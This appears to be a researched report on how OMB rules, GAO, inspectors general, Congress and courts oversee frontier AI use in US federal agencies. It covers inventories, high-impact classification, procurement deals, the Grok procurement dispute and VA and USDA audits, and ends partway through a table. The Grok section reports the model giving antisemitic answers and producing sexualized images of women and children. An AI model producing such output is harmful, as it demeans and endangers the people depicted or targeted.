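# Oversight of Frontier AI Use Inside United States Executive Agencies

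## Who checks the executive branch, and what frontier AI changes

United States executive agencies are the departments and offices that answer to the President, from Veterans Affairs to the Department of Defense and the CIA. The White House budget office sets rules for these agencies, inspectors general audit them from within, Congress funds and questions them, and courts hear lawsuits from people they have harmed. This oversight developed when human employees did the agencies' work and recorded what they did. Agencies have now given millions of employees access to frontier models.

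A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually made by a private company. Federal employees mostly use OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. The user types a question or instruction in ordinary language, called a prompt, and the model produces text, computer code or images. Older government software tended to do one job, such as scoring tax returns for signs of fraud. Anyone with a login can ask a frontier model to do that, draft a speech or compare two contracts.

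### What agencies do with the models

Most daily use is office work, such as looking things up, summarizing documents, drafting and revising text, and writing meeting minutes. Some projects analyze documents or images on a larger scale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives two examples in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). The Department of Health and Human Services had begun extracting information from publications to spot polio outbreaks in places previously thought free of the disease, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had begun automating parts of its medical imaging. Programmers use the models to write code. Employees also build agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching files, filling in a form and sending it, without a person directing each step.

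The largest deployment is at the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for service members, civilian staff and contractors. By September 2026, about 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the portal and roughly half a million used generative AI nearly every day, according to a deputy undersecretary quoted in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). Officials also gave a higher count of users, reported in Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). Personnel had built 100,000 agents with the portal by the spring. The department is also extending frontier models to its secret and top secret networks.

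The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, negotiates discounts with AI companies through its OneGov program. In May 2026, a GSA official said the program had made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to GovExec's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). Many of them may never use the tools. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, actually use AI.

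Most civilian agencies must compile, and largely publish, a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which covers every kind of AI, old and new. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That total is 105 percent higher than the official 2024 count of 1,757. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, puts the rise at 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Some of the growth comes from better reporting, and some comes from NASA, which went from fewer than 20 entries to 425. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that better reporting and new use probably both contributed, along with NASA's increase.

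### The bodies that check

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues memoranda that bind agencies on AI use and purchasing. It requires the inventory. It also requires extra safeguards for high-impact AI, which it defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. Because OMB answers to the President, it can discipline an agency that departs from the President's policy but offers little protection against the policy itself.

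An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both the agency head and Congress. A 1978 law and its later amendments created most of these offices. The law entitles inspectors general to their agency's records, with some exceptions for national security, and they publish much of what they find. They can recommend changes but cannot order them, and the President can remove many inspectors general from office.

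Congress writes the laws that agencies carry out, funds the agencies, and can summon officials and demand documents. It relies on GAO for detailed work. For a report on generative AI requested by two senators, GAO examined inventories and interviewed officials in an audit that ran from June 2024 to July 2025. OMB replaced its main AI rules during the audit. GAO also reviews OMB's own work, and reported in March 2026 that OMB's AI guidance left gaps on privacy. GAO's findings, like those of an inspector general, are advisory. In April 2026, it recommended that four agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. All four agreed, but if they had refused, GAO could only have told Congress.

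Federal courts can give orders to agencies, and can set aside a decision that breaks the law or that the agency cannot justify from the record it had at the time. But a court can act only after someone with a concrete injury sues, and suing is hard for people who do not know what the agency did. Courts can also hear disputes about record-keeping. In August 2026, former National Archives officials urged an appeals court to enforce the law on retaining presidential records, according to American Oversight's *Trump administration endangering national security with records law stance* (2026).

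### Four requirements of a check

To work, an outside check must do four things:

1. learn that a use exists;
2. obtain the records;
3. understand them;
4. be able to impose a consequence.

An audit that doesn't involve AI shows how these fit together. Suppose an office that pays disability benefits starts refusing far more claims than it used to, and the inspector general wants to know why.

The problem is fairly easy to discover, because refused applicants write to their members of Congress, the monthly figures jump, and employees talk. The auditors then ask for a sample of case files, each containing the application, the medical reports, the examiner's notes and the letter of refusal. They can follow the notes because examiners write them for other examiners to use, and they can ask the author about any note that makes no sense. Suppose they discover that a manager told staff to refuse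 every claim with a certain form missing, which the regulations do not permit. The inspector general cannot reverse the refusals, so someone else has to act. The agency head can discipline the manager and reopen the cases, Congress can attach a condition to next year's funding, or a court can throw out a refusal and order a new decision.

If any one of the four is missing, the other three do little good. Auditors who never hear about the manager's instruction will not ask for the files, and if everyone ignores even a perfect audit, the applicants will still not be paid. Different bodies can supply different parts, as they do here, as long as what one body learns reaches another that can act on it.

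### How AI strains the checks

The inventory is organized by "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency applies AI to its work. This works for a system that reads X-rays but poorly for a chat assistant, which can serve thousands of purposes that nobody declares. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) accepts that listing every instance of AI in off-the-shelf products would be "impracticable". Agencies may therefore report each of twenty common uses once for the whole organization, including producing first drafts, summarizing long reports, generating code and managing security controls. A single entry for first drafts can cover both a parking notice and a memo on whose security clearance to revoke. OMB requires a separate entry for any high-impact use, but someone in the agency must first notice that an employee's conversation with a chatbot has become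 a principal basis for a decision. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory.

Auditors could also once trace large software purchases through budget requests and contracts, but these records have become less useful for tracking AI. Until November 2026, an agency could buy a year of Gemini for 47 cents, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Newer agreements tie the price to the amount of use. GSA announced half-price ChatGPT on those terms from October 2026, and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a 40 percent discount for Claude. Usage-based bills should show how heavily an agency relies on a model, but not what it uses the model for.

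Records are a harder problem, because an official who refuses a benefit claim after consulting a model may put a short letter in the file and leave the reasoning in a chat window. Whether anyone can retrieve that chat a year later depends largely on the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to preserve evidence of their decisions. The National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, said in its August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer is a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, passed it around, or saved it in its own systems for official business. Research that an employee never uses is probably not a record, and an agency does not necessarily "receive" text that is only stored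 on an AI company's servers.

By that standard, the exchange behind the refused claim could well be a record, since the official relied on it, but the agency may still delete it. The Archives allow agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to make a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If the agency classifies the prompts as intermediary, it can delete them the day the letter goes out. Each agency is also mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record.

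Long practice supports the Archives' position. Rough notes that an official never circulated or relied on were not records before AI, and saving every keystroke would leave auditors with too much trivial material to search. The guidance also requires agencies to keep enough for "proper scrutiny by the Congress", and it does not alter the separate duty to preserve evidence for lawsuits. Still, when notes are missing from a paper file, an auditor can question the official who made the decision. An official who relied on an AI model may know only that it recommended a refusal. Asking the model again may produce a different answer, and the agency may have since switched to a newer model. Brookings contrasts this with an ordinary database query, which administrators can trace step by step. The people best able to explain an AI system may not work for the government. Among the deployed uses in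 the inventory whose origin agencies disclosed, 72 percent involved contractors.

AI also reduces the number of people who know what an agency is doing. Large undertakings have always needed many employees, any of whom might refuse, complain to the inspector general or testify. A manager who wanted to search 200,000 benefit files for grounds to stop payment would once have needed many examiners, some of whom would have asked whether the order was legal. A few officials with enough AI agents might be able to do the same work, depending on how much staff work a given amount of computing can replace.

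So far the worry rests more on reasoning than on documented abuse, although the conditions for abuse are visible. Brookings notes that the current administration has explicitly linked AI deployment to cuts in the federal workforce. Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026) describes Defense Department officials speaking with some pride of using GenAI.mil to write reports for Congress. An employee who assembles such a report by hand tends to learn where its figures are weak, and a committee can call that employee to a hearing.

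AI may make some of this easier to police. An agent can log every step it takes, which no human clerk does, and an inspector general with complete logs might reconstruct an office's conduct more exactly than interviews allowed. That requires the agency to turn logging on and keep the logs. The National Archives points out that some products let the user turn logging off.

### The price of going slowly

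Delay also does harm, and that harm is harder to see than the harm from a bad decision. If automated imaging finds tumors sooner, a veteran whose hospital waits a year for approval goes that year without it, and nobody opens an investigation. A polio outbreak spreads further when analysts find it late. Delay can also put savings at risk, and GSA claims $1.15 billion in savings from OneGov as a whole. Graham reported that the Department of Defense's chief AI officer responded to calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The remark was about building AI, not auditing its use, but the same reasoning applies to oversight, because a force that must clear each new tool with a reviewer may face an opponent that did not. Defenders of executive discretion can add that voters elect a President to run the agencies, while an overseer who holds up a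 useful system seldom has to answer for the delay.

The evidence is mixed on how much of the slowness comes from oversight. Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies in GAO's study said existing federal policy, such as data privacy rules, could hinder generative AI. The interviews and data that Brookings collected point more to a shortage of technical staff, a cautious office culture, cumbersome purchasing, and a budget process that starts a year and a half before the money arrives. Weaker audits would not fix these problems. Brookings also lists low public trust as an obstacle and recommends more openness to speed adoption. In September 2026, the AI chief at the Department of Defense expressed fear about a lack of computing capacity.

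Oversight conflicts with speed most directly when a check must happen before deployment, as with the impact assessment that OMB requires for high-impact AI. An audit after deployment doesn't delay the system's use, but it comes too late for anyone the system has already harmed.

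## The budget office's rules for civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, regulates civilian agencies' use of AI mainly through three memoranda. Two were issued on April 3, 2025: M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. M-26-04, issued on December 11, 2025, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. All three are instructions to agencies, not laws. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the full title of M-25-21, states in a footnote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone who loses a benefit because an agency ignored that memorandum would therefore need a separate law to sue under.

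### Chief AI officers and the high-impact test

M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memorandum from 2024 and applies to nearly all executive agencies, including independent regulators. It gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. The officer must promote AI throughout the agency, but also keep the inventory, set up the process for identifying risky uses, and oversee compliance. The White House stressed promotion in its *Fact Sheet* (2025), describing the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) found that some officers are career officials with expert staff, while others are temporary or combine the job with unrelated duties.

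The memorandum's strictest duties apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect interests such as civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to jobs, credit or government services. OMB presumes that fifteen listed kinds of use are high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding claims for benefits. An official who believes a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who must show OMB the explanation if asked.

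Most disputes are about the words "a principal basis", which OMB does not define. Having a human make the final decision does not automatically exempt a use, but an agency can argue that the AI only informed that person. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. Langevin also found the phrase in the 2024 definition, which predates M-25-21, but Brookings reports that agencies at that time had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes.

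The phrase leaves a lot of room for interpretation, for example in hiring. OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, but the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

### The seven practices and the exceptions

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

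1. Test the system before deployment. An agency that cannot see a commercial model's code can send it questions and examine the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, data, costs, expected benefits, and effects on privacy and civil rights. An employee who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for harmful effects and for changes after deployment.
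4. Train its operators to interpret and act on its output.
5. Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An existing appeals process can serve.
7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

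A chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system after determining in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year. OMB does not have to approve the waiver, but the officer must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

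The other exception is for pilot programs of "limited scale and duration", but OMB sets no numerical limits for either. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, people should be able to opt out when possible, and the seven practices apply only "where practicable". Langevin identifies this exemption as new in M-25-21. She also finds that the Trump administration dropped the 2024 requirements to notify the public in plain language and to let people opt out of some AI decisions.

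M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, which have their own rules. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the seven practices, and most basic and applied research is also exempt from them. The practices do apply to the Department of Defense's systems outside national security, such as an ordinary personnel system, but the department does not have to list those uses in an inventory.

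### What agencies must ask of sellers

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to contracts that result from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025, and to renewals. Contracts must let the agency regularly test a system using data the vendor cannot see, and must bar the vendor from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without consent. They must also protect the agency from becoming dependent on one vendor. Vendors cannot stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but the memorandum has no similar provision for sharing them with Congress or GAO, which must use their own powers to obtain them.

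M-25-22 also required GSA to build an online library of contract language and purchasing lessons, open only to executive agencies. A year later, GAO recommended that four agencies collect such lessons systematically.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) carries out the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

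Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that breach the principles.

An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. It should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. It does not require an agency to publish the vendor's documents or its own conclusion about the model.

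OMB issued another memorandum in spring 2026 to encourage purchases of commercial products and services, according to FedScoop's inventory article. GSA was also drafting a standard AI contract clause. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organizations in asking GSA to remove the unbiased AI terms from the August draft. They argued that nobody had defined "objectivity" well enough to measure it, and that an administration could use its own tests to push developers toward its politics. They praised other changes, including new privacy protections and the removal of a term that required models to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that objected. GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a deviation from the normal purchasing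 regulations. Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

### One chatbot, from trial to inventory

A benefits office might want to draft letters refusing claims with a commercial chatbot that its examiners may already use for other writing. M-25-22 exempts common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, but it does not exempt a chatbot, because AI is the chatbot's main purpose. The inventory rules are looser, because OMB's single entry for first drafts can cover this use. That entry can cover a great deal of work. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If examiners start drafting refusals with the chatbot on their own and nobody recognizes the use as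 high-impact, the public may see only that general entry.

The office then runs a formal pilot on 2,000 claims. The chief AI officer certifies the pilot and the agency tracks it internally, but M-25-21 does not require the agency to publish the certification. Pilots normally belong in the yearly inventory, and the 2025 edition was due at OMB by December 22, 2025. A pilot that began in February 2026 and ended in October could be missing from both the 2025 edition and the next one, because OMB requires a "retired" entry only for uses that appeared in the previous inventory. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists between editions but does not require it.

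After the pilot, the agency has to decide whether the chatbot is high-impact. Deciding benefit claims is on OMB's list, but the manager can argue that an examiner makes each decision and the chatbot only writes the letter. That argument is good if the examiner reads the file first and tells the chatbot what to write, but poor if the chatbot reads the file and proposes a refusal, and the examiner approves sixty refusals a day. An office working either way could send the chief AI officer the same explanation. If the officer accepts it, the agency may be able to treat the chatbot as another tool for first drafts, without its own entry. M-25-21 calls for public summaries of these determinations, but OMB's later reporting guidance sets a deadline and a procedure only for waivers.

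If the agency instead labels the chatbot high-impact and deploys it fully, it must answer nine questions about risk in its public inventory entry. Seven are multiple choice, including questions about whether the agency has completed an impact assessment and whether there is an appeals process. The agency can keep the assessment private. The Department of Labor keeps its assessment forms in a "secure repository", according to FedScoop. A reader of the inventory can therefore learn that someone reviewed the chatbot, but not how often it wrongly proposed refusing a claim.

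The agency may also withhold all or part of the entry on the grounds that allow it to refuse a freedom of information request. If the chatbot also looked for signs of fraud, for example, the agency might argue that publishing details would help people evade detection. OMB does not accept embarrassment or a wish to hide lawbreaking as reasons, and it still receives the entry when the agency withholds it from the public. When an agency withholds a use that has a waiver, it must still publish how many practices it waived.

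A person who is refused benefits may never learn that the agency used a chatbot in their case. The budget office's memo M-25-21 requires agencies to offer a chance to appeal where appropriate, and the ordinary benefits appeal can meet that requirement, but the memo does not require the refusal letter to mention AI.

### How agencies have complied

The inventories reveal a good deal despite these gaps. FedScoop learned from entries by the Department of Health and Human Services that one of the department's agencies uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the President's orders against diversity programs. The inventories also show that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO.

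Agencies labeled 445 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory high-impact, or about 12 percent. Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). In 2024, under the old definitions, agencies put 351 uses in the equivalent categories, about 16 percent of that year's total. Another 110 uses in the 2025 inventory were of a kind OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agencies decided they were not.

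Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk label. Nine of these were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. However, agencies kept the label on 175 other uses after the rules changed and added it to eight that had not had it before.

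When the April 2026 deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table shows some of the results.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the risk questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
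| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, though its inventory showed monitoring plans and an independent review still unfinished |
| State | Gave no information about an appeals process for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from a records system, and had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement |
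| Energy | Removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot uses at a national laboratory |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

Homeland Security's silence mattered most to outside observers because its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them through a database search. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year. FedScoop reported no penalty for any agency that missed it.

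Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. It published that figure on April 15, while agencies were still revising their entries, so the share may have fallen since. Agencies may also have done work they did not report, or reported work they did poorly. Someone with access to the underlying records has to check, as the inspectors general at Veterans Affairs and Agriculture have begun to do.

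Waivers have been rare. The one that FedScoop described exempts a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the Energy Department did not classify the tool as high-impact. The small number of waivers could mean that agencies find the practices manageable, or that they are removing the high-impact label instead. An agency must justify, renew and publish a waiver, while removing the label lifts all seven practices at once. A count of waivers alone could therefore miss some of the ways agencies avoid the rules, so changed labels need to be counted too.

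### The dispute over Grok

xAI's Grok offers a test of whether OMB will apply its principles to a particular product. On August 28, 2025, a coalition led by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) urged OMB to block Grok from federal agencies. The groups cited a pattern of ideological bias, erratic behavior and tolerance for hate speech. On September 10, senators asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about Grok's antisemitic answers. He replied that the examples "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate" and that the President's order existed to help avoid such behavior. Fifteen days later GSA announced that any agency could have Grok for 42 cents, under an agreement lasting until March 2027.

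The coalition sent a second letter in October, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025). Its third letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), came in February after Grok had produced sexualized images of women and children. The groups asked OMB to suspend Grok, investigate how the government had approved it, publish any safety tests, and state whether anyone had checked the model against the President's order. The coalition told Decrypt that OMB did not answer the first two letters.

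The groups had strong evidence that Grok had behaved badly, but some of their legal claims were weaker. They argued that M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using any AI whose risks they cannot control. The memorandum applies that duty to high-impact AI, which would not normally include a chatbot that helps with office writing. The examples in the letters also came from Grok's public service, not from federal employees' use of it. M-26-04 fits the complaint better, but OMB issued it after GSA signed the Grok agreement. For existing contracts, OMB requires agencies to add the new terms only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before they exercise an option to extend. An agency that placed a new order for Grok after December 11, 2025, had to include them.

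Adoption continued on a small scale. The Office of Personnel Management put Grok into production in early 2026, according to FedScoop. In May, Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) described weak demand despite the price. Reuters had found Grok in only three of the more than 400 federal uses it reviewed, mostly for tasks such as drafting documents, The American Bazaar reported. Agencies may have preferred other models on their merits, which would limit the harm without any action by OMB. That preference would not answer the coalition's question about whether anyone had checked Grok against the rules. M-26-04 gives outsiders no way to demand an answer, so they must persuade Congress, a court or GAO to ask. Wilkinson's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026) reports that members of Congress have separately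 questioned the President's use of AI to inform military operations.

### Light rules and self-judgment

The administration argues that earlier rules made agencies too cautious. In a statement released with the April 2025 memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the government's slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025). The White House wanted agencies to approve AI much as they approve other software, without new layers of review. One of its examples of agency AI was a Veterans Affairs system that helps clinicians find lung growths during cancer screening.

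This approach has merit because an outside reviewer would struggle to examine thousands of uses, and a hospital knows more than OMB about how its doctors read scans. The administration also kept most of the earlier safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who criticized agencies for missing the deadline, told FedScoop that M-25-21 kept a significant number of the Biden-era practices.

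Critics reply that each agency judges its own compliance with the rules. The chief AI officer, whose job is to promote AI, certifies pilots, grants waivers and oversees decisions about which uses are high-impact. The independent reviewer works for the same agency. OMB can demand explanations, but it also leads the President's campaign for faster adoption. Langevin accepts that agencies need to evaluate risks in their own settings but wants them to follow more consistent procedures.

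The record under earlier rules supports the critics' worry about self-reporting, but it also suggests that stricter rules alone would not solve the problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, ten of which agreed with theirs. Homeland Security agreed to correct its inventory, but GAO still found gaps in the new version the department sent in March 2024.

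## Inspectors general at Veterans Affairs and Agriculture

Inspectors general can check an agency's claims about its AI against internal records that most outsiders never see. In the first half of 2026, the offices of inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA OIG) published reviews of their departments' AI. Each office found that its department had put AI into use faster than it had added safeguards.

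### What the Inspector General Act allows

Seventy federal bodies have a statutory inspector general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The Inspector General Act of 1978 governs 63 of them. Outside national security matters, an agency head may not stop these inspectors general from conducting audits or investigations.

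The U.S. Code gives inspectors general "timely access to all records" their agency has about its programs. Only a law that expressly names the inspector general and limits this access can override it. If a hospital system keeps the prompts its doctors type into a chatbot, its inspector general can ask for them.

Inspectors general can also subpoena documents and electronic data from outside parties, which could include AI companies, and federal courts can enforce these subpoenas. They cannot subpoena federal agencies. If an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general reports the refusal to the agency head, who may have ordered it. A later amendment to the U.S. Code requires the inspector general to notify Congress if the agency still has not complied 30 days after that report.

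An inspector general must post recommendations online within three days of sending the final version to the agency head. The agency head has six months to decide what to do about each recommendation in an audit report, and must finish the work within a year of the report. If the agency misses the one-year deadline, the inspector general lists the unfinished item in every half-yearly report to Congress until the agency completes it. If the inspector general reports "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the agency head must pass that report to Congress within seven days.

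Inspectors general cannot order changes, partly because an inspector general who ran a program would later have to audit their own decisions. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about recent proposals for inspectors general to help design anti-fraud systems.

### Chatbots in veterans' medical care

Veterans Affairs lets its health staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in material such as an appointment transcript and adds an instruction. The tool drafts a note or summary, which the clinician can copy into the patient's medical record.

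VA OIG began its review on October 14, 2025, and lost more than three weeks to a government shutdown. It considered one finding important enough to publish early. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on January 15, warned that the department's health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on June 11.

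The department could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools, so the inspectors looked at internal discussion forums, one of which had 10,997 active users over 90 days. They also found an app, made by two employees, where staff had shared 135 prompts. Of these, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing, and six for other purposes. The department did not select or evaluate the prompts.

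VA OIG cited a study of AI-written clinical documentation in which the AI hallucinated, or presented something false as fact, at a rate of 1.5 percent. The study rated 44 percent of those errors as major because they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also omitted 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were major. The wording of a prompt can affect how many mistakes a model makes, and VA OIG did not publish error rates for the department's own tools.

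Responsibility for the tools was loosely organized. The health system's National AI Institute, which had three employees, worked informally with the department's chief AI officer. Neither team coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when they gave clinicians the chat tools. The center's AI lead told inspectors there had been only one meeting about AI with the health system's digital office. Other health offices could develop or buy AI without either team's formal approval.

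The department was more careful with Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. It classified Scribe as high-impact, which triggered the budget office's seven minimum practices. It did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared did a similar job. Department leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasized each user's responsibility. VA OIG called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, such as an entry in a medical record.

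After the January memorandum, a department official defended clinicians' use of AI, saying that they use it only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). One of the department's AI leaders told inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG accepted that this view fitted the budget office's instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucracy.

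A clinician is also responsible for Scribe's notes, so human control does not explain why Scribe is treated differently. The department could argue more convincingly that staff also use the chat tools for harmless work, such as rewording an email, and that nobody can test every possible use. That would be a reason to classify only the clinical uses as high-impact. The 2025 inventory form has a category for uses "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", where the department could have shown that it had considered the label and rejected it, but Nextgov reports that it placed nothing there.

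The inspectors then looked for signs of harm in the reports that staff file about medical errors and near misses. The reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and none mentioned AI. That is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and the medical records do not show which notes AI helped to write. If a clinician copied a wrong dose from a chatbot's draft, a colleague would probably report an ordinary medication error. In 2025, the patient safety center had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, to add AI to the list of causes, but the request had not led to a formal decision.

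The January memorandum brought some quick changes. The department gave the patient safety center a place on an AI subcommittee, and the center planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to use it. The final report made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, the official who runs the health system:

1. Define which clinical uses of the chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
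2. Evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards used for tools such as Scribe.
3. Add AI risks to existing patient safety programs, and train staff to report problems.

The under secretary agreed with the second and third recommendations, but with the first only "in principle". The department promised guidance covering tests before deployment, continued monitoring, training and penalties for misuse. Its target date for all three is April 2027, about 15 months after the first warning and a year after the budget office's deadline for safeguarding high-impact AI. VA OIG did not ask the department to suspend clinical use in the meantime. In July 2026, VA OIG still listed all three as open.

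### Agriculture's unauthorized systems

USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published on May 12, 2026, is mainly about computer security. Inspectors examined all 82 AI uses that the department had listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. They used that edition because the department did not publish the next one until January 2026. Neither the inventory nor the results are limited to frontier models.

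The inspectors checked whether each use had an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to let a system run and accept the remaining risk. The department's rules require this authorization before a system goes into use, and staff must keep the paperwork in a central database. The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 uses had no authorization and did not appear in the database. Two of the other nine lacked required documents.

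USDA OIG blamed the department for prioritizing AI adoption over security and governance. No senior official had formally reviewed the risks of those 73 uses and accepted responsibility for them. USDA OIG did not report a data breach, and a system without an authorization may still be secure.

The inspectors also picked eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked for the analysis behind each classification. The chief information officer's office had not performed or documented the required reviews. Because the eight were not a random sample, the result does not show how many of the other 74 had the same problem.

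The department had complied with some of the budget office's rules by appointing a chief AI officer and publishing a strategy and an inventory. But it had not updated its internal policies, written a policy for generative AI, or introduced the minimum practices for high-impact AI. Someone who read only the department's public documents could have missed most of these gaps.

USDA compiles its AI inventory by asking the people responsible for AI uses to report them once a year. USDA OIG concluded that it could not verify that the inventory was complete or accurate. It warned that poor inventories can encourage "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval from the information technology department.

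The chief information officer's office agreed with all four recommendations.

| USDA OIG's recommendation | The department's plan | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether AI uses are high-impact | Require a standard impact assessment for every AI use | September 30, 2026 |
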